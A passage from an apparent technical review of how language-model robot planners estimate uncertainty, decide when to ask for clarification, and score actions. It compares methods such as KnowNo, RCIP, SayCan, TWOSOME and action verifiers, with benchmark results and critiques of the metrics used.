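Sometimes a robot can resolve its uncertainty by collecting more information. Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, have a robot explore a building to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. After each new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability of each answer and the relevance of the view. Each answer then receives a score:

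score = relevance × (probability − 1)

The program rules out an answer if its score falls below a calibrated threshold, say −0.5. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. In a hallway, where the view has a relevance of 0.1, the score is about −0.1, so "yes" remains possible. In front of the dishwasher, where the relevance is 0.9, the same probability gives a score of about −0.86, and the program rules out "yes". The robot stops when only one answer is left.

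Calibration covers whole explorations, as in KnowNo's multi-step version, so the right answer remains a candidate at every step in the chosen share of explorations. The researchers calibrated the threshold on 300 simulated explorations and tested it on 200 others. This method did clearly better than a rule that stopped exploring once the model's probabilities were concentrated enough on one answer.

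The guarantee limits how often the program rules out the right answer, but if several answers remain when time runs out, the robot has to guess and may be wrong. In separate tests without a stopping rule, only about 60% of answers were right even after the longest explorations, mostly because the model misread relevant images. The error rate can also be higher among explorations that end early, as it can among KnowNo's unaided choices.

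This approach needs no truthful helper, but the buildings and questions must still resemble those used for calibration. A new exploration strategy would produce different images, so it would require new calibration runs.

### Limiting mistakes and questions together

A KnowNo user can set a coverage target but not a maximum help rate. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents RCIP, a method that can limit both the error rate and the help rate. RCIP tries many combinations of threshold and temperature, and uses 400 calibration examples to test whether each one keeps both rates below their limits. The user can choose any combination that passes. If none passes, the user has to accept more mistakes or more questions, or find a better predictor.

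RCIP chooses the temperature during calibration and uses a stricter statistical test to allow for the number of combinations of settings it tries. The robot asks only when the person's possible intentions call for different actions. If the person might be sorting by "vegetables" or by "produce", and both mean the same bin, the robot does not need to ask.

In one simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room through five narrow hallways without the robot knowing which hallway the person had chosen. With a target success rate of 85%, RCIP succeeded in 86% of trials and asked for help in 27%. KnowNo succeeded in 87% but asked in 58%. A robot that never asked succeeded in 59%.

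RCIP can in principle weight some mistakes more heavily than others. A developer could count putting a metal bowl in the microwave as a loss of 1 and putting a toy in the wrong bin as 0.1. But a limit of 0.05 on the average loss would allow either harmless mistakes in half of all tasks or dangerous ones in 5%. A separate limit on dangerous mistakes would be safer, and RCIP can handle several limits at once. The hallway results do not test this use, because all wrong actions counted equally.

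The limit on questions is weaker for tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can take the robot into situations that the calibration data do not cover. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the error limit to the question limit. If calibration allows errors in 15% of tasks and questions in 30%, the guaranteed maximum for questions is 45%. RCIP still requires truthful answers and calibration data from similar people and environments.

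### Changing environments and wrong answers

Wang, He and Kantaros suggest robust conformal prediction for tasks that differ from the calibration tasks. It maintains coverage for any task distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The user has to choose this distance without knowing how much the robot's surroundings will change. A larger distance makes the prediction sets bigger, so the robot asks more questions.

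If a person gives the robot a wrong answer in a task with several steps, the wrong action stays in the prompt for later steps, so the robot's situation no longer matches the calibration data.

For a single step, the effect is easier to limit. If people give a wrong answer to a share w of the robot's questions, then

success rate ≥ coverage − help rate × w

With w at 5%, wrong answers could reduce success by 3.2 percentage points at a help rate of 63%, and by 2.1 points at a help rate of 42%. A robot that asks less often therefore also depends less on accurate answers. To guarantee 85% success at the lower help rate, a developer could calibrate for slightly more than 87% coverage, though the stricter target would lead to some extra questions. The developer would also need to measure how often real users answer wrongly.

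## Do confidence scores reveal ambiguous instructions?

KnowNo and the methods built on it have the robot ask a person whenever more than one option scores well enough. This makes sense if the cause is an ambiguous instruction, but a planner can be unsure for other reasons, and then asking does not always help.

### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose a ceramic mug and a glass mug are on a table, and the language model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the one to pick up. At least three situations could produce these numbers.

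| Reason for doubt | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The person's wish is unclear | "Bring me a mug", from someone who has a favourite | Asking the person |
| The model lacks knowledge | "Bring me the mug that is safe in the microwave" | Reading the label or looking it up |
| The action is impossible | "Bring me a mug", when both are too wide for the gripper | Telling the person, or changing the plan |

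Asking helps most when the person's wish is unclear, because only they have the missing information. Someone who wants a microwave-safe mug may not know which mug is safe, and if the robot can't lift either mug, learning which one the person prefers doesn't help. The model may also be confident in an action the robot can't perform. If the person names the ceramic mug, the model may give it a probability of 0.95, and the robot will reach for it without asking, even if it is too wide to grip.

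Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make a similar distinction. Ambiguity in a request calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for looking something up or handing over the task. The standard way to separate the two imagines many versions of a model, all consistent with its training data:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

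The formula measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 when one option is certain. Suppose two versions of the model each give the ceramic mug and the glass mug a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it comes from ambiguity. If one version instead gives the ceramic mug a probability of 1 and the other gives the glass mug a probability of 1, the averaged probabilities and the total are unchanged, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the versions, which indicates missing knowledge.

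A robot normally runs only one version of its language model. The disagreement term is then zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as ambiguity, even when the cause is ignorance. The formula also doesn't measure whether the gripper can hold the mug, so SayCan and LAP need a separate score for feasibility.

### Clear and vague versions of the same task

A direct way to test for ambiguity is to change only the instruction and see whether the robot becomes more likely to ask. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks for this purpose. One pair consists of "Fill the glass food storage container with honey" and the same instruction without the word "glass", in a kitchen that also has a plastic container. Language models helped write the tasks, and people checked them.

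The vague tasks fall into three groups. In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a personal preference, and the robot should ask. In another 42.5%, the robot should use common sense, for example to choose a toaster for toasting bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe plate. The robot is expected to work out the common-sense and safety cases by itself, and the benchmark counts a question about them as a mistake. This is debatable for safety, where an unnecessary question does much less harm than a wrong guess.

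Besides the help rate, Ivanova and colleagues used four measures:

- Intent coverage is the share of keywords from the intended action that appear in the prediction set.
- The correct help rate is the share of tasks in which the robot made the right choice about whether to ask.
- Set size correctness compares the prediction set with the set of objects the person might mean. It divides the number of options in both sets by the number in either, so a set with only the glass container would score 1/2 in the honey task.
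- Ambiguity differentiation is the share of pairs in which the vague task produces a larger set than the clear one.

The tests covered KnowNo, LAP and the method from *API Is Enough*, which replaces token probabilities with repeated queries. All three used conformal prediction with a target of 80%, calibrated on 100 AmbiK tasks. One simple baseline had the model give a single action and label it "certain" or "uncertain", and another never asked for help.

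### Asking at the wrong times

The help rates show little sign that the conformal methods recognised vague instructions.

| Method and language model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 2 7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
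| Repeated queries, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Repeated queries, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated queries, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

Many combinations of method and model almost always asked for help or never did. LAP, for example, never asked with any model except Llama 3. The other combinations asked about as often when the instruction was clear as when it was vague. With GPT-4, the repeated-query method should have asked only about preference tasks, but it asked about them slightly less often than about clear tasks.

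Ambiguity differentiation looks better at first:

| Language model | KnowNo | LAP | Repeated queries | "Certain or uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 40% | 44% | 0% |

According to the paper's text, only the repeated-query method reached 10%, but this doesn't match the paper's figures, in which KnowNo exceeded 10% with all four models. KnowNo fell to 1% only when Llama 2 wrote the options and a smaller model, Flan-T5, chose between them.

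Even so, chance alone could produce a score of 40%. If set sizes varied at random, the vague task would have the larger set in half of the pairs where the sizes differed, so the score could reach nearly 50%. A better measure would subtract the pairs in which the clear task had the larger set. Llama 3's nearly identical help rates suggest that much of its 40% is noise.

The figures for GPT-3.5 are also inconsistent, because it scored 27% with a help rate of zero. By the paper's definition, a vague task counts toward the score only if its set is larger than the paired clear task's set, which must contain at least one option. The vague task's set must then contain at least two options, and a set of that size also counts as asking for help. The help rate therefore could not be zero, unless the researchers also counted pairs in which the clear task's set was empty.

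The plain "certain or uncertain" prompt often covered the person's intent better than the conformal methods. With GPT-4, its intent coverage was 69% on clear tasks and 33% on preferences, against 9% and 2% for KnowNo. With Llama 2, however, the repeated-query method covered 46–53% of the intent on the vague tasks, about twice as much as the plain prompt. The baseline that never asked for help scored exactly zero with every model, which is hard to explain because it also had the model propose one action. Some of the differences may therefore come from the prompts or the keyword matching.

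Intent coverage of 2% is surprisingly low for a method with an 80% target, even though conformal prediction guarantees a different kind of coverage. One cause may be that calibration and testing used different rules for what counts as correct, when the guarantee requires the same rule in both. For preferences, calibration accepted any object the person might have meant, while the test accepted only the one the person did mean. This difference can't explain KnowNo's low scores on clear tasks, though.

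### What happened on KnowNo's own tasks

Ivanova and colleagues also ran KnowNo on the 300 mobile-robot tasks from its original study. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time and asked for help 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues had reported 87% and 86%. The slightly different model and the lower success target (80% instead of 85%) may each explain part of the gap in success rates.

The original result therefore holds up reasonably well, and the disagreement is about harder tasks from a different distribution. KnowNo's scenes have three or four objects and its kitchen requests need one step, while AmbiK's scenes average almost 23 objects and its plans have more than seven actions.

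But the rerun shows that KnowNo can reach its target without separating clear instructions from ambiguous ones. Ivanova and colleagues count only 170 of the 300 tasks as ambiguous. The robot asked for help on 85% of the tasks, or about 255, so even if it asked about every ambiguous task, it also asked about at least 85 of the 130 clear ones.

AmbiK tested these methods with language models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models may interpret vague instructions better, but more recent tests suggest that they still often fail to ask for help.

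### Robots that do not decline

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested six vision-language models on 6,069 instructions, each paired with one of 1,250 photographs from robot datasets. A robot should not carry out any of these instructions as given. Some were unclear, such as "Hand me my favorite drink" with several drinks in view. Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or referred to an object that was not there. A response counted as abstaining if the model expressed doubt or asked for clarification instead of planning the action.

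Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the robot planner Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Across all six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the named object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. The models apparently detected missing objects much more readily than extra matches. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was picking one of the possible targets.

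The 2.6% probably makes the practical problem look worse than it is. If someone asks for a wooden block and there are four, any of them may do. AmbiK's definition of ambiguity is stricter, since it requires that a wrong choice could have undesirable consequences.

More reasoning did not help. In the GPT-5.4 family, higher reasoning settings reduced the abstention rate, perhaps because the model used the extra steps to find a workaround. Model size made little difference. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect, as a test on 1,000 of the instructions showed:

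| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With a rule on when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples of abstaining | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Perhaps the models could recognise most of the problems but did not treat declining as an option. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may have a useful signal of uncertainty that it does not use when choosing actions. The main experiments have no comparison set of instructions that the robot should carry out. A robot that refused everything would therefore score 100%, and the table doesn't show how often the new prompts would also block reasonable requests.

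### Separate scores for the request and the action

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) ran tests on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Half of the instructions were clear, and the other half left out either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere".

At each step, the model outputs two numbers, request uncertainty and action confidence. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the person probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 if critical details are missing. If it is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Action confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its next action is to make progress. In the two-mug example, request uncertainty should rise if it is unclear what the person wants, and action confidence should fall if the mug is too wide. Action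 confidence still does not distinguish missing knowledge from an impossible action.

Matsnev compared this with a prompt that asked for a single confidence score. Both versions could ask for clarification.

| Language model | Right decisions about asking, one score | Right decisions, separate scores | Vague tasks that led to a question, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 76% | 48% |
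| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75% | 64% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59% | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 52% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 72% | 73% |

On average, separate scores raised the share of right decisions from 58% to 68%. Matsnev's main result is a 73% improvement in F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of vague tasks that prompted a question. That result makes the method look better than it is, because an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of about 0.67 when half the tasks are vague, and the separate scores averaged 0.68.

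The new prompt also explains at length how to spot an incomplete request, so some of the gain may come from that explanation rather than from having two separate scores. In a similar test with online shopping, the separate scores led to right decisions only 49% of the time on average, about the same as guessing.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 also cut the share of vague household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. Matsnev set the threshold by hand, so it has no guarantee like KnowNo's. Across all five benchmarks in the study, average task success fell slightly, from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this drop to the model reasoning about whether the request was clear instead of about the task.

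### Treating a question as one possible action

A robot also has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, have a language model list the assumptions behind its plan and arrange them in a decision tree. Each branch assumes that certain things are true or false and ends in an action, which can be a movement or a message. The planner then scores each branch:

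score = likelihood of the assumptions × gain if they hold − weighted cost of the action

With invented numbers, the choice between the two mugs might look like this:

| Action | Assumption | Likelihood | Gain | Weighted cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the ceramic mug | The person wants it | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Bring the glass mug | The person wants it | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
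| Ask which mug | The person will answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The robot asks. If the person usually drinks from the ceramic mug, the likelihood that they want it might rise to 0.80. Bringing that mug would then score 0.67, and the robot would no longer need to ask.

The product of likelihood and gain resembles SayCan's and also assumes that an action achieves nothing if its condition fails. This planner mainly adds the cost and the explicit assumptions. In two simulations of agents working together, it was more successful and more efficient than planners that relied on frequent messages. But the language model supplies the likelihoods and gains without calibration, so the planner will ask too rarely if the model is overconfident about what the person wants.

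The choice of question also affects how much the robot learns. If four mugs are equally likely and two are red, the answer to "Do you want a red one?" provides 1 bit of information. If only one is chipped, the answer to "Do you want the chipped one?" provides about 0.81 bits. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), the robot asks about the visible feature that best separates the candidates, while also considering how easily a person can answer. In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the language model searches a graph of objects and their relations to find the source of the ambiguity before it writes a question.

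Questions that merely sound good may not help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to generate clarifying questions for software agents that handle shopping and airline requests. When they rewarded the model for how much the answer raised the probability of the user's true goal, average task success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. When they instead based the reward on another language model's ratings of the questions, success fell to 13.2%, even though the agent received more than twice as many clarifications.

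### Can current models still supply KnowNo's scores?

The leading closed models now mostly withhold the letter probabilities that KnowNo needs. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's models still returned them up to GPT-5.4, the latest that Hsiao used. In October, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reported that requesting them from OpenAI's newer Astra model produced an error. Neither paper checked Gemini 4. A developer who wants to use the original KnowNo may therefore need a model with open weights, which can run on the developer's own computers.

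A planner can also use stated confidence, where the model writes down how sure it is of each option. A developer could calibrate these numbers in the usual way, but models tend to favour a few round values. If a model gives 90% to most of the right options and many of the wrong ones, no threshold can separate them, and the prediction sets will be large.

Stated confidence has improved for single answers. Hsiao tested models that judged the quality of texts, such as whether a summary was faithful to its source. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had been overconfident before and having it argue both sides before answering reduced its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 8.9% to 3.8%. Stated confidence was also more reliable than token probabilities on the more subjective judgements, though only recent GPT models allowed this comparison. *ConfidenceBench*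 (2026) found calibration errors of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 34 points for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The results are much worse when a model has to act over several steps. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions by searching for information and estimate at each step its chance of getting the final answer right. It succeeded 72% of the time, but its early estimates were about 25 percentage points too high. They also tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in ALFWorld. At the step where an attempt first went wrong, both models' confidence in the action averaged about 85%, so a robot that asked for help only when its confidence fell below 80% would probably have missed many of these mistakes.

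## Do the planner's scores predict task success?

SayCan's product is a score for the next skill. To choose well, a planner needs an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed if the robot starts with that skill. The two can differ because an easy and sensible skill may leave the robot in a bad position for later steps.

### A skill that blocks the next one

In an invented case, a person asks a one-armed robot to put a bag of chips in a closed drawer.

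| First skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product | Task then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the chips" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 10% |
| "open the drawer" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 70% |

SayCan has the robot pick up the chips. This fills the robot's only hand, so it can't open the drawer. The task succeeds only in the few runs where the planner has the robot put the chips back down.

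The last column is the action value, which assumes that the robot continues by its policy after the first skill. If A is the affordance score,

action value = A × P(task succeeds if the skill works) + (1 − A) × P(task succeeds if the skill fails)

Suppose the task succeeds 85% of the time once the drawer is open. If the drawer sticks, the robot is back where it started and will probably pick up the chips next, which leads to success 10% of the time. The action value of opening the drawer is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. SayCan's derivation uses a similar sum, but it replaces the probability of task success after the action works with the language score, and the probability after the action fails with zero. The language score is 0.4 for the drawer, where the true probability is 0.85, and 0.6 for the chips, where it is 0.10.

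If Ahn and colleagues had given the reward at the end of the task instead of at the end of each skill, their value functions would have learned action values, which are harder to reuse. One value function for "pick up the chips" works for every instruction that involves chips, but the action value of picking them up also depends on the instruction and on the rest of the policy. For example, if the planner always put the chips down before opening the drawer, picking them up first might lead to success 60% of the time.

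For this task, the product ranks the worse skill higher. Its scores are also poorly calibrated, since 0.54 and 0.32 are far from the actual success rates of 10% and 70%. Poor calibration alone would not change the robot's choice. For example, halving every action value would leave the ranking the same.

### Higher success with the same scores

If a person sees the robot standing at the drawer with its hand full and opens the drawer for it, the task might succeed 90% of the time instead of 10%. But the product for picking up the chips is still 0.54, so the robot will make the same choice next time. Retries also raise the success rate without changing a skill's affordance score. A skill that works 70% of the time will work at least once in two independent attempts 91% of the time.

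The success rates of Inner Monologue and KnowNo are therefore weak evidence on their own about the quality of the scores, because feedback or a person's answer can make up for a doubtful choice.

### Longer names and common phrases

The language score also favors skills with shorter names, which can affect even the choice of the next skill. Suppose a language model gives every word in two skill names a probability of 0.8. "Open the drawer" then scores 0.8³, or 0.51, and "open the top drawer of the cabinet" scores 0.8⁷, or 0.21. The planner would choose the first skill even if the robot were twice as likely to succeed at the second. Ren and colleagues found that calibrating directly on the probabilities of whole steps worked poorly, and KnowNo avoids the problem by scoring single letters.

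Common phrases have an advantage too. If a person needs a ramekin, the instruction might raise the probability of "pick up the ramekin" from 0.0001 to 0.004 and that of "pick up the cup" from 0.02 to 0.04. The first probability rises 40-fold and the second only doubles, but the cup still scores ten times higher, whether or not there is a cup in the room. Dividing each score by the phrase's probability without the instruction would reverse the order. Grounded Decoding omits this division because it assumes all commands are equally likely before the instruction is given.

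Small changes in wording also affect the scores. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, report that leaving "the" out of "pick up the tomato" makes the probability of "tomato" extremely low. Mentioning an object several times in the scene description raises the scores of actions that involve it.

### Training the probabilities on results

Tan and colleagues' method, TWOSOME, corrects for length and then trains the language model on the results of its actions. The correction takes an average over the words in each name:

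normalised score = (product of the token probabilities)^(1 / number of words)

Both drawer skills now score 0.8. The program divides each score by the total for all available actions, so the results add up to 1, and then picks an action at random using the results as probabilities.

Averaging over tokens instead of words would overcorrect for length. The model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", and once it has generated "ch", "op" is almost certain to follow. If their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95, the probability of "chop" is 0.095. Taking the geometric mean over the two tokens raises its score to 0.31, above a one-token action with a probability of 0.20. Averaging over words leaves the score at 0.095, because "chop" is one word.

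For the training, Tan and colleagues kept the language model, LLaMA 7B, frozen and added a small set of adjustable parameters. They also added a critic, which is a value function for the whole task. Training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage:

advantage = action value − value of the current state

If the robot in the chips example chose each first skill half the time, the value of the starting state would be 0.40. Opening the drawer would have an advantage of +0.30 and picking up the chips −0.30, so training would make opening the drawer more likely. The final probabilities would not be action values, because the policy could learn to open the drawer almost every time even though the task succeeds only 70% of the time. The critic predicts reward, but TWOSOME discards it after training.

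One test task closely resembles the chips example. In the VirtualHome simulator, an agent has to bring milk and chips to the living room, turn on the television and sit down. It can't turn on the television with both hands full, so it has to put something on the coffee table first. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task and no other reward.

When TWOSOME averaged scores over words, it learned the best policy on the television task and the three others, which were heating a pancake and preparing two salads in a simulated kitchen. Without any correction for length, it learned quickly at first on three of the four tasks, but its performance then dropped sharply. A reinforcement-learning agent without a language model failed the television task, even after the researchers removed irrelevant actions from its list.

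Tan and colleagues describe the untrained language model as similar to SayCan, but they set every affordance score to 1. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether TWOSOME would beat SayCan with working value functions, though it does show that training on rewards can teach a planner about consequences that its original probabilities didn't reflect. Training takes a lot of computation because the language model has to score every available action at every step.

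### Adding an estimate of payoff

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, keep SayCan's two scores and multiply them by a third:

score = language score × feasibility × payoff

A small model learns the payoff from successful expert plans. The last action in a plan has a payoff of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. Actions from unrelated plans have a payoff of 0.

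Suppose δ is 0.6 and an expert opens the drawer, picks up the chips, puts them in the drawer and ends the plan. Opening the drawer then has a payoff of 0.6³, or 0.216. If the model assigns a payoff of 0.05 to picking up the chips first, the scores become 0.32 × 0.216 = 0.069 for opening the drawer and 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027 for picking up the chips, so the robot opens the drawer.

The payoff measures how close an action is to the end of an expert's plan, not how likely the task is to succeed. All the expert plans succeed, but the first action of a long plan has a very low payoff.

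The researchers tested SayCanPay in four simulated settings, each with two language models, Vicuna and Flan-T5. They also compared choosing one action at a time with a search that kept the three best partial plans. The table gives the mean of the eight results for each method.

| | Language score alone | With feasibility (SayCan) | With payoff (SayCanPay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, one action at a time | 40% | 53% | 58% |
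| Reached the goal, three partial plans | 49% | 61% | 63% |
| Reached it in as few steps as the expert, one action at a time | 28% | 40% | 44% |
| Reached it in as few steps as the expert, three partial plans | 31% | 44% | 49% |
| Reached the goal on unfamiliar problems, one action at a time | 24% | 15% | 16% |

Adding payoff helped less than adding feasibility. This may be because the feasibility model had already learned something about order. During training, an expert's later actions counted as infeasible at earlier points in the plan, even when the robot could have carried them out. In the chips example, the model would learn to rate picking up the chips first as infeasible only because the expert opened the drawer first.

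The learned scores did not transfer well to unfamiliar problems. Most of the drop in the last row comes from a task that involved putting blocks in bowls, where some colours were new and some plans were longer. Flan-T5 alone solved 94% of these problems, but adding the feasibility score reduced this to 26%, and adding the payoff score reduced it to 18%.

Hazra and colleagues also ran a test that measures the ranking more directly. They replaced the language model's suggestions with a set that always contained the right action and two distractors. SayCanPay then reached the goal in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 50% to 88% when Vicuna made the suggestions. Many of the original failures must therefore have happened because the right action was not among the candidates, and better scoring could not have prevented those failures.

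### Checking whether a sequence of skills fits together

Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, check the later steps of a plan before the robot moves. For each skill in a sequence, a learned model predicts the state that the skill will produce, and the next skill's value function estimates its chance of success from there. The estimate for the sequence is a product:

P(all skills succeed) ≈ value of skill 1 now × value of skill 2 in the predicted next state × …

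In the chips example, opening the drawer, picking up the chips and putting them inside might have values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.65. If the robot picks up the chips first, opening the drawer with a full hand might have a value of 0.05, which lowers the product to about 0.04.

Text2Motion also adjusts how the robot performs each skill. To bring a distant box within reach, for example, the robot has to pick up a hook and pull the box towards itself. Gripping the hook in the middle may be easiest, but could leave too little of it free to reach the box. Text2Motion chooses the grasp that gives the whole sequence the best chance of succeeding.

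The language model generates several complete plans, and the program keeps the feasible one with the highest estimate. If no plan is feasible, the program adds one skill, chosen by its language score times its value in the predicted state, and the language model generates complete plans again from that point. The program can check when to stop because the language model has translated the instruction into explicit conditions such as "the blue box is on the rack".

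Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time on six kinds of tabletop task, with ten arrangements of the objects for each, compared with 13% for the best earlier language-based planners. The researchers' versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue never exceeded 20% success on any task, although they completed 50–80% of the subgoals. They often chose reasonable next steps and then got stuck, as in the chips example. Inner Monologue did only slightly better than SayCan here, even though it received a description of every new state.

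Text2Motion's estimate is closer to an action value than SayCan's product, but it counts a plan as failed if any skill fails, so it leaves out the benefit of retries. It also needs the positions of all the relevant objects, and errors in the predicted states affect every later value.

The value functions can also be wrong. They may give different estimates for two equally difficult plans that place a cup and a dish on a rack in different orders. They also give high values to some impossible skills, such as placing a dish that the robot isn't holding. Text2Motion therefore trains several value functions for each skill and rejects the skill if their estimates differ too much. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that value functions need to be more accurate for planning than for learning a policy, because in planning they have to recognise failures as well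 as successes.

### Re-ranking sampled movements

Newer methods apply learned scores to the movements themselves. A vision-language-action model can generate several short movements from the same camera image. A second model, often called a verifier, scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the vision-language-action model unchanged.

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a value function for this purpose, called V-GPS, on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations. Each time step in a recording has a reward of −1, except the last three, which have a reward of 0. A high value therefore means that the task should be finished soon. Their training method lowers the values of movements unlike those in the recordings, which the value function might otherwise overrate.

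On six real tasks, V-GPS raised the success rate of Octo, a small robot model, from 24% to 44%. On one task, Octo often dropped a mushroom before it was over the cloth, and re-ranking doubled its success rate. In simulation, the same value function raised the average success rate of five robot models, but the gain was three percentage points or less for three of them.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on 20 million pairs of movements. In each pair, the better movement was the one closer to what a human expert had done. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, RoboMonkey raised the success rate of the robot model OpenVLA from 35% to 60%. V-GPS lowered it from 35% to 30%, but with ten trials per task, that is only two fewer successes.

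An action can differ from an expert's and still succeed, so closeness to the expert's movement does not measure the chance of success. If the expert grasped a cup by the handle, the training data would count a firm grasp of the rim as an error. *E-TTS* (2026) describes its verifier's output as the likelihood that an action will succeed, but trains the verifier on the distance from expert actions.

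#### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Two methods from late 2026 learn from the successes and failures of the robot model they are meant to improve. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier, HDH, to estimate the action value directly. This is the chance that the task will succeed if the robot makes a given movement and then continues as usual. The researchers recorded 100 attempts at each task and labelled every movement with the final outcome of its attempt. HDH also receives information about the robot's recent observations and movements, which may help it recognise which parts of the task are finished.

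These labels are noisy. If the robot grasps a mug well and drops it a minute later, the good grasp counts as part of a failure. With enough data, these errors will average out because good grasps will appear more often in successful attempts, but 100 attempts is a small number.

During much of an attempt, such as when the arm is moving through empty space, all the sampled movements are nearly the same, so the choice between them hardly matters. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the samples differ inside the robot model and gives more weight in training to moments when they differ a lot, such as just before a grasp.

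DiVeR's score is not a probability of task success. If the training data contain equal numbers of examples from successful and failed attempts, the ideal score satisfies

score / (1 − score) = odds of success after this movement / odds of success overall

If the robot normally succeeds 90% of the time, a movement that also leads to success 90% of the time scores only 0.5. The scores still rank movements correctly, which is enough for re-ranking.

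The table compares the four methods on real robots. The tasks and robots differ, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Success without re-ranking | Success with re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | How soon the task will be finished | 24% | 44% |
| RoboMonkey | Closeness to an expert's movement | 35% | 60% |
| DiVeR | Whether a movement is typical of successful attempts | 58.3% | 71.9% |
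| HDH | Whether the whole task will succeed | 44.7% | 67.3% |

On DiVeR's four real tasks, a verifier trained without the extra weighting reached 65.6% success, so roughly half the gain came from the weighting. HDH's gain was much smaller in simulation, where success rose from 78.8% to 82.3% over 600 episodes, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

When Hsieh and colleagues had two large general models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, choose between the same pairs of movements, neither achieved a higher success rate than HDH. Both were also far too slow. A typical decision took 28 seconds for GPT-5 and seven for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.7 seconds for HDH. This may be partly because a general model has little experience of judging a movement from a list of numbers.

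In *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a neural verifier reached 68.6% success on 512 new episodes, 9.4 percentage points above a baseline fitted directly to labelled episodes. A simpler verifier built from decision trees reached 76.4%, so a larger or more complex verifier is not always better.

### Testing the scores themselves

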